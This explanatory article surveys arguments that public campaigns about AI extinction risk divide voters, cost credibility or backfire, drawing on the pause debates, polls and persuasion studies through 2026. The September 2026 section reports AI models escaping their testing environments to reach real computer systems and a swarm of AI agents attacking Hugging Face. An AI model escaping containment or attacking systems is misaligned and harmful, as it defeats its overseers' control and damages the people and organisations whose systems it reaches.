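# Arguments that public campaigns about AI risk polarize or backfire

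## The dispute over taking AI risk to the public

Since 2023, people who fear that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have disagreed about whether to take their warnings to the public. Supporters of public campaigns argue that governments will not restrain a wealthy industry until voters press them to. Critics, many of whom share the fear, reply that a campaign can make restraint harder to achieve.

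The fear is mainly about systems more capable than today's. AI companies are trying to build machines that outperform people at almost every intellectual task, and researchers do not know how to guarantee that such machines would pursue the aims their makers intended, which is known as the alignment problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that sufficiently capable AIs will develop their own goals, come into conflict with humanity as a result, and defeat it. Others who take the danger seriously are less certain. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but he also thought that if the world never built advanced AI, it would more likely than not end in catastrophe or steep decline within a century.

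### Two strategies

A public-first strategy for reducing AI risk relies mainly on informing and mobilizing the general public, while an insider strategy relies on working directly with officials, experts and AI companies, away from public attention. Most early effort went into insider work, as people concerned about AI took research jobs at the companies, advised legislators or joined think tanks.

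Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists insider successes including the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the testing and disclosure requirements in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired researchers from leading companies to test their models. These gains proved fragile when President Trump rescinded the executive order and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its act. A rule that voters never asked for has few defenders when the government changes, which is one argument for going public. The argument is not decisive, because a new majority can also strike down a popular rule, especially one associated with the losing party.

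In practice, organizations combine these strategies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, turned from technical research toward policy and communications. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* named policymakers as the main audience but said that reaching them alone would probably not be enough, because elected officials want to please their constituents. MIRI's staff left protests to other groups, but they rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic and stay inside the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered respectable at a given time. They wrote that other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, that audiences had grown numb to politics as usual, and that only the full message would move governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

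### From the pause letter to a bestseller

The public phase began on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its eventual 31,810 signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. "Pause" has since become the usual word for any halt, temporary or open-ended, to the development of more powerful AI. The letter was a compromise, and Alexander observed that hardly anyone supported only a six-month pause and that people signed to show support for one of the stronger positions behind it.

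Yudkowsky stated one of those positions a week later in *Time* magazine. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries, and wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He had hopes of outsiders because friends had told him that people hearing about extinction risk for the first time tend to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities). He found that saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to persuade the industry.

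Much of the argument over strategy then took place on two websites. LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's writings, is a forum for improving human reasoning. The team that runs it states in *Welcome to LessWrong!* that its main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It opened in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog, according to its own wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports it.

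Readers of the EA Forum began disputing the *Time* article immediately. One predicted that the proposal would fail and damage its supporters' credibility with people who wanted both safety and the benefits of AI. Another had sent the article to four friends outside the field. One friend concluded that it made sense to slow AI drastically; a second agreed about safeguards but found the writing overwrought. A third commenter saw a choice between staying friendly with the big AI companies while speeding up alignment research, and getting governments to slow AI even if this angered the companies. He leaned toward the latter but cautioned that a few quiet years could make the warnings look like false alarms.

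On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was also meant for people outside the field. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Michael Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The statement proposed no policy, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign.

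In September 2023 the EA Forum held a debate on pausing AI and collected the posts under *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. Alexander wrote that the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause would be, whether it was possible, and whether it would help.

Two years later, on September 16, 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI wrote in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) that a main goal was to get people talking, "Not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone." By then, Soares had appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and *The Atlantic* had printed an excerpt. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there was scientific consensus on its safety and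 "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed it. Another wave of warnings followed in September 2026.

### Elmore's case for advocacy

Holly Elmore defended public campaigning in the 2023 debate with an essay called *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*. She had just begun leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office, and she wanted a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, until developers could proceed safely. Much of the later criticism of public campaigns responds to her premises.

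Elmore began with examples from history. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and Frederick Douglass's speeches strengthened the will to abolish slavery in the United States, the suffragists of the National Woman's Party pressed President Wilson and legislators toward votes for women, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving helped bring about a drinking age of 21. She granted that cause and effect are hard to prove in such cases, but argued that the stakes of AI justify a method that works only some of the time. Her examples show that advocacy can succeed, though one victory, the temperance movement's national ban on alcohol, lasted only from 1920 to 1933. Because all of them are campaigns that won, they can't be used to estimate how often campaigns fail or do harm.

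Her next premise was that public advocacy was neglected. She thought people in AI safety had kept to insider work partly because the public had until recently dismissed the risk as science fiction, and partly because the field attracted technical minds. Advocacy calls for other skills, so it would not take people away from research, and it costs little. The public also seemed to agree with her. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 82 percent of American adults wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI. One reader replied that Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI, which matters if the pause has to be global. Neglect is now the most dated of her premises, because a bestseller and a petition with a six-figure number of supporters have since taken the issue to the public.

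Elmore's third premise was that outside pressure makes insiders stronger. Her model was the animal welfare movement, in which she had worked. The Good Food Institute welcomed an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods in a clean-meat startup while the Humane League targeted Tyson in public campaigns. On this view, companies make voluntary commitments when the alternative looks worse. In the same way, AI companies that now grant safety testers access as a favor might beg for testing to relieve pressure from the public and the government. Radical demands would also make moderate ones, such as licensing, look reasonable. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates. One commenter on Elmore's essay had met people who would not listen to arguments about animal welfare because confrontational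 vegans had yelled at them. Another wondered whether Microsoft executives would still have signed the extinction statement if protests had started half a year earlier.

Her last premise was that "Pause AI" is a better message than "Align AI," which takes too long to explain, or "Regulate AI," whose supporters may want conflicting things. "Pause AI" is short and, she argued, hard to misread in a harmful way. She also argued that it would make companies responsible for showing that their products are safe, and that campaigners could leave the drafting of policy to legislators. Yet Alexander sorted the positions in the debate into five: a simple six-month pause, a pause timed to just before AI becomes dangerous, a pause until regulators are ready, a total stop, and no pause. David Manheim, a participant who favored a regulatory pause, was surprised at how misleading the terms were, because many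 opponents had been attacking something that supporters did not propose. If specialists writing at length could misunderstand each other this way, a slogan is unlikely to mean the same thing to all voters.

Elmore called politicization the biggest danger. If Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", she wrote, the phrase would become partisan overnight, and his opponents would begin to side with those who want AI to go faster. She thought campaigners could do little to prevent this beyond building a politically diverse coalition. She also thought that AI would become politicized whether or not they spoke up, and that if they stayed silent, the industry and politicians would frame the issue. One sympathetic reader called this treatment cursory and wanted to protect the progress that quiet work seemed to be making in Congress, Britain and the EU.

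### What counts as backfire

Elmore's Trump scenario describes a campaign that backfires, meaning that it lowers the chance of reaching its own goal. A campaign that leaves that chance unchanged fails without backfiring. For example, a petition fails if legislators ignore it, but backfires if it turns willing legislators against a bill. Nobody can observe the outcome both with and without the same campaign, so a claim of backfire always rests on a judgment about what would otherwise have happened.

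Opposition alone does not meet the definition of backfire. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups, launched with more than $100 million to support candidates aligned with a "pro-AI agenda". Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. An industry facing regulation would probably spend such money even without public campaigns. To count the spending as evidence of backfire, a critic would have to show that public campaigning provoked more of it than insider work would have, and that the resulting harm outweighed what the campaigning gained.

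A protest can be unpopular without backfiring. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand home insulation, and the public disliked it. But researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credit the protests with greatly raising the issue's profile. Transformer reports that more moderate groups went on to win policy changes. The activists, however, said that direct action had not achieved their goals.

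### Campaigning for a pause and pausing

The AI researcher Nora Belrose also used the word "backfire", but in an objection to the policy of an AI pause itself. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, her contribution to the 2023 debate, she expected that if pause advocates got their way, real governments would enact a pause that covered only some countries and left chip development alone.

She argued that such a pause would do harm in three ways. First, alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on capable models, and a pause would confine them to GPT-4 or weaker. Second, chips would keep improving. She cited a rate at which performance for the price doubles every two and a half years, which would make hardware sixteen times as cost-effective by the end of a ten-year pause. Developers could then make a sudden leap in capability, which she thought far more dangerous than gradual progress because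 it leaves little time to notice and correct mistakes. Third, the least cautious researchers would move to countries outside the agreement or work in secret. Manheim disputed her pessimism about international agreements, pointing to the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and on human cloning. Elmore accepted that accumulated hardware was a real danger, but expected the benefit of extra time for research to outweigh it.

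Belrose's argument against a pause matters most if a campaign succeeds. The objection to campaigning applies even if a pause would be an excellent policy, because it concerns how campaigning affects the chance of getting one. A person can therefore want a pause but believe that rallies will delay it, or oppose a pause but think citizens should hear what the heads of AI companies have signed. Facts about chip prices are relevant to Belrose's argument, while polls, persuasion experiments and the behavior of legislators are relevant to the objection to campaigning. The two arguments overlap in Belrose's expectation that the question of when to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue, cut off from the state of safety research.

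Critics argue that public campaigns about AI risk can backfire in three main ways. Warnings can divide voters by party, so that a measure with support in both parties becomes identified with one. Campaigners can lose credibility, or lose control of their message to allies with other aims, as the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted in September 2025. Public pressure can also alienate the researchers and companies whose cooperation campaigners need, or lead governments to speed up the race to build AI.

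## How warnings about AI can divide voters by party

Critics who expect public warnings to divide voters argue that a campaign raises the salience of AI, meaning how much attention the issue gets and how much it weighs in people's political choices. Once voters care, politicians have a reason to take sides. Most people have no firm views on how to regulate frontier models, so they follow elite cues, which are signals from trusted politicians or commentators about which side a party's supporters should take. Legislators who then work with the other party risk losing their own voters, so a compromise that was possible when the issue got little attention becomes harder to reach.

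The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a general account of this kind of change in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. A small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups can manage an issue for years, adjusting policy in small steps. Then a crisis, a new moral framing or a social movement pushes the issue into open party conflict, where policy can change suddenly.

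One writer on the EA Forum applied this account to AI by comparing it with gun control, which officials used to treat mainly as crime prevention. In 1977 the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending a right to bear arms, and views on guns became part of party identity. Some states have since let people carry guns without a permit, while others have passed "red-flag" laws for taking guns from people judged dangerous. But supporters of both parties widely agree on some limits, such as barring people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns. The parties might also agree on some AI measures after a split, so the harm would depend on how many measures safety requires.

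### The climate comparison

People who worry that warnings about AI will divide voters by party usually cite climate change as a precedent. In 2023 a LessWrong writer who had done academic research on cognitive biases pointed out that about half the public became more skeptical of human-caused warming as the evidence for it grew and experts came to agree. The writer feared that forceful arguments about AI would have the same result.

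The writer attributed polarization to motivated reasoning and confirmation bias combined with social rewards. In this account, people gain by sharing the important beliefs of those around them, so they drift toward arguments that support those beliefs. Another common explanation is the psychological "backfire effect", in which an individual shown evidence against a belief holds it more firmly, which is different from a campaign backfiring. The writer thought this effect was probably not the cause, because it seems to occur only in some situations, perhaps among people inclined to invent counterarguments.

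If this is right, evidence can still persuade people as long as their own side has not made the belief embarrassing. The writer thought AI had an advantage as an issue because most people's views on it were weak and did not yet follow party lines. The writer advised showing respect and not overstating certainty, because an audience that feels talked down to will look for reasons to dismiss the speaker.

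One reader added that fossil-fuel companies had paid think tanks to confuse the public about the climate, and wondered whether AI companies would do the same on that scale. If this organized opposition did much of the damage, scientists might not have prevented it by speaking more gently.

### Persuasion and polarization together

Polarization is a widening gap between the views of opposing parties' supporters, whatever happens to the average view. Suppose two parties, A and B, have equal numbers of voters, and half of each party's voters favor a licensing law for advanced AI. After a year-long campaign warning about AI, support rises to 80 percent in A and 60 percent in B. Average support has risen from 50 to 70 percent, and a 20-point gap has opened between the parties. Voters have polarized, but the campaign has not backfired, because the law is more popular in both parties than before.

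Now suppose the leader of B denounces the warnings, and support in B falls to 36 percent while A still reaches 80. The average is 58 percent, 8 points higher than at the start. But most of B's voters now oppose the law, and if it can't pass without B's legislators, the campaign has backfired even though it won over more people than it lost. A pollster has to measure support in each party separately, and more than once, to tell these cases apart.

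### September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). The next day Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, endorsed Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

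*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the issue's salience grew more in a week than in the past year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay on September 12 calling for slower development. He cited a July attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "pacing" would be worth the drawbacks, and Elon Musk also called for more government oversight.

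President Trump responded on September 14 by posting that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) noted that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. On September 19, Trump again called the campaign against AI a hoax and blamed the "Radical Left".

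This was a clear elite cue, and almost the reverse of the one in Elmore's "Pause AI" scenario. Not all Republican politicians followed Trump. Diana Paulsen reported in ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, had called for slowing AI development so that the government could catch up. His Democratic opponent still used Trump's posts against him, telling voters that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted. Rogers had not publicly responded. His position shows how a president's cue can put pressure on a candidate who agrees with the other side.

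### The attacks on AI safety advocates

For the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston examined the online backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting it, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" ("doomer" is a mostly dismissive label for people who think AI may well cause human extinction). Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, but each spiked right after Coxon resigned.

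Johnston wrote that the most active accounts included those of the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks's podcast, and several political groups, such as the industry-backed Leading the Future. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

The study is good evidence of what these accounts posted and when. It is weaker evidence that they coordinated, because people who share an opinion will also post at the same time when news breaks. Johnston looked for accounts that were pushing the narrative, so his collection can't show what share of all criticism came from industry or how many voters saw it. He is also a party to the dispute, because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies, and he writes as someone who takes the warnings seriously. He concedes, though,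 that many well-funded groups were working to publicize AI risk.

### What the polls found

The most direct evidence of a widening gap comes from a question YouGov asked in 2023 and again in September 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. These figures compare people by ideology, which overlaps with party but is not the same. The result is closer to the first invented case than the second, since liberals became more worried and conservatives hardly changed.

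Polls that report results by party used different questions, so they can only be compared roughly. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers in August 2023, in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), and in June 2025, in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In December 2025, Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favored careful development, with Democrats more likely than Republicans to want a slower pace. Two YouGov polls taken three weeks apart in May 2026 found modest gaps between the parties. The gaps were much larger after Trump's posts, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and in the AP-NORC poll described in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

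| Date of poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% | 78% | WIOD |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| May 9–11, 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | YouGov |
| May 29–June 1, 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
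| September 18–21, 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |

The AP-NORC poll surveyed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points for the whole sample. Compared with YouGov's May polls, it suggests that Republican concern about the speed of AI fell by 15 points or more while Democratic concern stayed about the same. If the shift is real, it is the pattern critics fear. But the pollsters used different panels and worded the question differently, and a partisan gap in one poll does not prove that the gap has widened.

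Democrats and Republicans still agreed on some points. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86 percent favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Since only 9 percent were opposed, a large majority of Republicans must have been in favor.

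Support was weaker when pollsters mentioned foreign rivals. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. A politician can therefore divide voters over AI by talking about China, without denying the danger.

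Neither party had a firm advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a mid-September *New York Times*/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling the issue. By early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 32 to 23 percent, with 44 percent trusting neither party or unsure, compared with only 20 percent on immigration.

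### Warnings or opposition?

The public heard many warnings about AI between the open letter of March 2023 and Pew's survey of June 2025, yet the survey found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned. This suggests that warnings alone do not divide voters. Warnings could still contribute to division, though, because the process starts when an issue becomes highly prominent, and AI was not yet a leading political issue.

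Republicans' views of AI changed as they would if voters took cues from political leaders. According to Navigator Research, Republicans' net view of AI (the favorable share minus the unfavorable) was +17 in December 2025, fell to −1 in September 2026 and returned to +15 in early October, after Trump's posts and an AI summit he hosted for technology companies. But the figure for all Americans also rose, from −9 to +1, so something other than loyalty to Trump may have contributed. Polls taken before and after an event can't isolate its effect, but an experiment that showed Trump's posts to some Republicans and not to others would come closer to doing so.

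Even if the opposition to the warnings divided voters, a critic of public campaigns can reply that the warnings predictably provoked that opposition. This reply has some merit. Trump had long opposed AI regulation, but he was not against every restriction, since his administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. The posts of September 14 publicly committed him to calling the danger a hoax, which makes it harder for him to act on it later.

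Still, September 2026 is an imperfect test of the public-first strategy. The alarm began with security incidents and an employee's resignation, and the heads of AI companies amplified it. Even if advocacy groups had stayed silent all year, Trump would still have had Amodei's essay to answer.

Perhaps AI would have become partisan anyway. A LessWrong commenter predicted in 2026 that AI safety would be a party issue by 2028 whatever its advocates did. The commenter argued that AI becomes more prominent as it grows more capable, and that a system with two parties and primary elections turns almost any prominent issue into a partisan one. The commenter wanted advocates to delay this and use "Secret Congress", a name for the way bipartisan bills can pass when few people are paying attention.

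The prediction is plausible, but it weakens the case for staying quiet as much as it supports it. If progress in AI will draw public attention to the issue anyway, campaigners can only hasten the partisan fight or delay it a little, and staying quiet helps only if Congress uses the extra time to pass legislation.

### Proposed remedies

Some advocates have tried to win over conservatives directly. In September 2025 a psychology professor who describes himself as a conservative spoke at the National Conservatism conference. It had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staffers. He had found people "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, so he spent most of his talk on how superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if everyone survived. He likened AIs that copy themselves to immigrants who would never assimilate, and called for a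 global campaign to ostracize anyone trying to build superintelligence.

The professor reported that his talk drew many good questions and interest from conservative media, which shows that conservative audiences will listen, though nobody measured whether they changed their minds. One reader called it manipulative for the professor to talk as if he shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. A message built for one party may also put off the other. The organizers put the talk on YouTube, where liberals can watch the professor attack AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists".

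The EA Forum writer who drew the comparison with gun control wanted to keep the issue technical. The writer's proposals included annual briefings for members of both parties, joint statements by experts with different politics, and standardized safety tests that would give everyone the same facts. The model was the effort to protect the ozone layer, where clear evidence and the industry's help in developing a solution kept the parties from dividing. Some of these conditions were present in the summer of 2026, when the companies themselves disclosed that their models had escaped, but the president still dismissed the danger.

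A staff member at ControlAI, a group campaigning for an international ban on superintelligence, advised experts who speak publicly about AI not to comment on other political disputes, because an offhand remark could lose part of the audience and give opponents something to use against everyone in the field. The attacks of September 2026 support this advice, since critics did search for such weaknesses. But some readers doubted that silence would be enough. One thought that people guess an expert's politics anyway, and another noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly named effective altruism as an enemy about an hour before the advice was posted.

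### The bills in Congress

The commenter who recommended quiet legislation cited the FRONTIER Act as a bill that almost every faction could accept, and credited it to the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December 2026 the revised act was one of three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

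None of these proposals had become law, and few Republicans supported the stricter ones. The SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company released an advanced model, came from Adam Schiff, a Democrat whom Trump has long treated as an enemy. The revised FRONTIER Act set no binding federal safety standards. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent agreed that companies should have to meet such standards, but there was not yet a bipartisan majority for a law imposing them.

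## How campaigns can lose credibility and control of their message

A campaign about AI risk can go wrong even if supporters of both parties are willing to listen. People may ignore a warning that frightens them or sounds like science fiction. If they do respond, opponents can claim that somebody paid for the response, and allies with other concerns can change what the campaign asks for.

### Whether people tune out extinction warnings

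*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons why talk of extinction might fail to mobilize people. People reminded of their own death tend to avoid the subject and cling to the views they already hold. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic to them. Finally, they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

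The researchers concede that they inferred all this from work on other subjects. They also count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that did mobilize the public. They say this was because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If so, reminding an audience of death does not by itself make it stop listening.

The team wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans, showing each person 15 random sets of four messages and asking them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children did consistently well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst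 theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so one of them has to come last. The team did not measure respondents' views before and after they saw the messages, and had no comparison group that saw none. Even the last-place message might make people more willing to act than no message would. The survey gives campaigners a reason to lead with jobs or children, but it is not evidence that talking about extinction backfires.

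*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an EA Forum post by a technology founder, describes a larger British experiment with similar results. Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 adults read about AI harms, and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

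The founder sees the same pattern in behavior. About 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a pause, while a petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town drew over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence drew far more signatures than the Pennsylvania petition, although people anywhere in the world could sign it.

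Two smaller studies tested whether warnings change minds. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent; 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

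These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and most were worried before it began. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if some of them left unimpressed, the results overstate the effect. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Still, the newcomers who answered were not put off by a blunt version of the message.

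In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot study of 100 Americans, 80 from the survey site Prolific and 20 from among his friends and family. Each read one of four short texts about AI risk, such as a story about a gradual loss of control. Reading and answering took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 81 percent said they were more supportive of regulation. The differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

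Wilson concluded that outreach is highly effective, but his study design can't support that. He had no control group that read something neutral, and he asked participants to judge how much their own views had changed. He offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", so participants could guess which answer he expected. Only two chose "less concerned", but others might have avoided it because they didn't want to disappoint him.

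Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain are stronger evidence. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* adds that people still worried more about present dangers. These studies suggest that warning about extinction is a relatively weak way to get people to act. None of them found that it turns the public against regulation.

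### Speaking plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) says he thinks campaigners lose credibility by softening their message. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, roughly, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it in 2024, a friend of Soares who helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thought that politicians took it for an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, and that people who truly expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He admits that both of them interpreted the veto to fit what they already believed.

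He found better evidence in the reception of his book. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, and a sixth gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. This suggests that a blunt message can persuade politicians who still think repeating it would hurt them.

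One reader agreed that people should state their concerns plainly but warned against treating them as obvious. Listeners who don't find them obvious may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares accepted the point and said that by courage he meant naming the real problem, which a person can do politely.

Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's program of briefing lawmakers, thinks the main obstacle is ignorance and that disbelief hardly matters. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (Alfour, 2026), he recalls experts warning him that he could not talk to politicians about extinction or superintelligence. His group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers anyway, and in just over a year 112 of them backed its campaign for binding regulation. He calls persuasion the easiest step because lawmakers who learn of the danger want to stay alive.

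A commenter counted only 35 members of the 650-seat House of Commons among the 112, looked up five of them at random, and found just one who had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader thought information might be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that passing a law that costs companies a lot of money takes conviction. Alfour's numbers refute the claim that politicians won't listen. They are weaker evidence about mass campaigns, because a private briefing is an insider method however blunt the briefer is. Policymakers may also be both uninformed and unconvinced. A July 2026 post, *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, blames low awareness among policymakers but adds that most of the people who shape AI policy do not believe the problem exists.

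### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht worries more about what happens once a movement forms around the message than about how the message is worded. He published his objections in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out.

Leicht's first point was that knowledge of which AI policies are useful soon goes out of date. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or limits on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, would already have been obsolete. A small group of experts can revise its proposals quickly, but ordinary supporters commit themselves to a particular demand and may feel betrayed when leaders drop it. The Brexit campaign held together people with very different motives because it had one large, fixed goal, and Leicht saw no comparable goal in AI safety.

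The ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for that autumn may be such a goal, since it doesn't depend on the current generation of models. But legislators would have to define which systems it covers, and that definition could go out of date too.

Leicht also argues that supporters can't see whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing sight of their purpose. But no one can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so supporters will drift toward causes with clearer stories and results, such as jobs, the environment or hostility to big technology companies. Movement capture occurs when allies with other aims come to decide what a movement asks for. A politician could then satisfy the movement with a popular AI law that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

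Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that in an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, people with a counterproductive understanding of the problem would take over. He cited the argument over data centers' water use as an example. PauseAI's American branch tries to avoid this by welcoming people concerned about AI for any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. This can keep an organization's own demands intact, but it does not bind outside allies or the legislators who write legislation.

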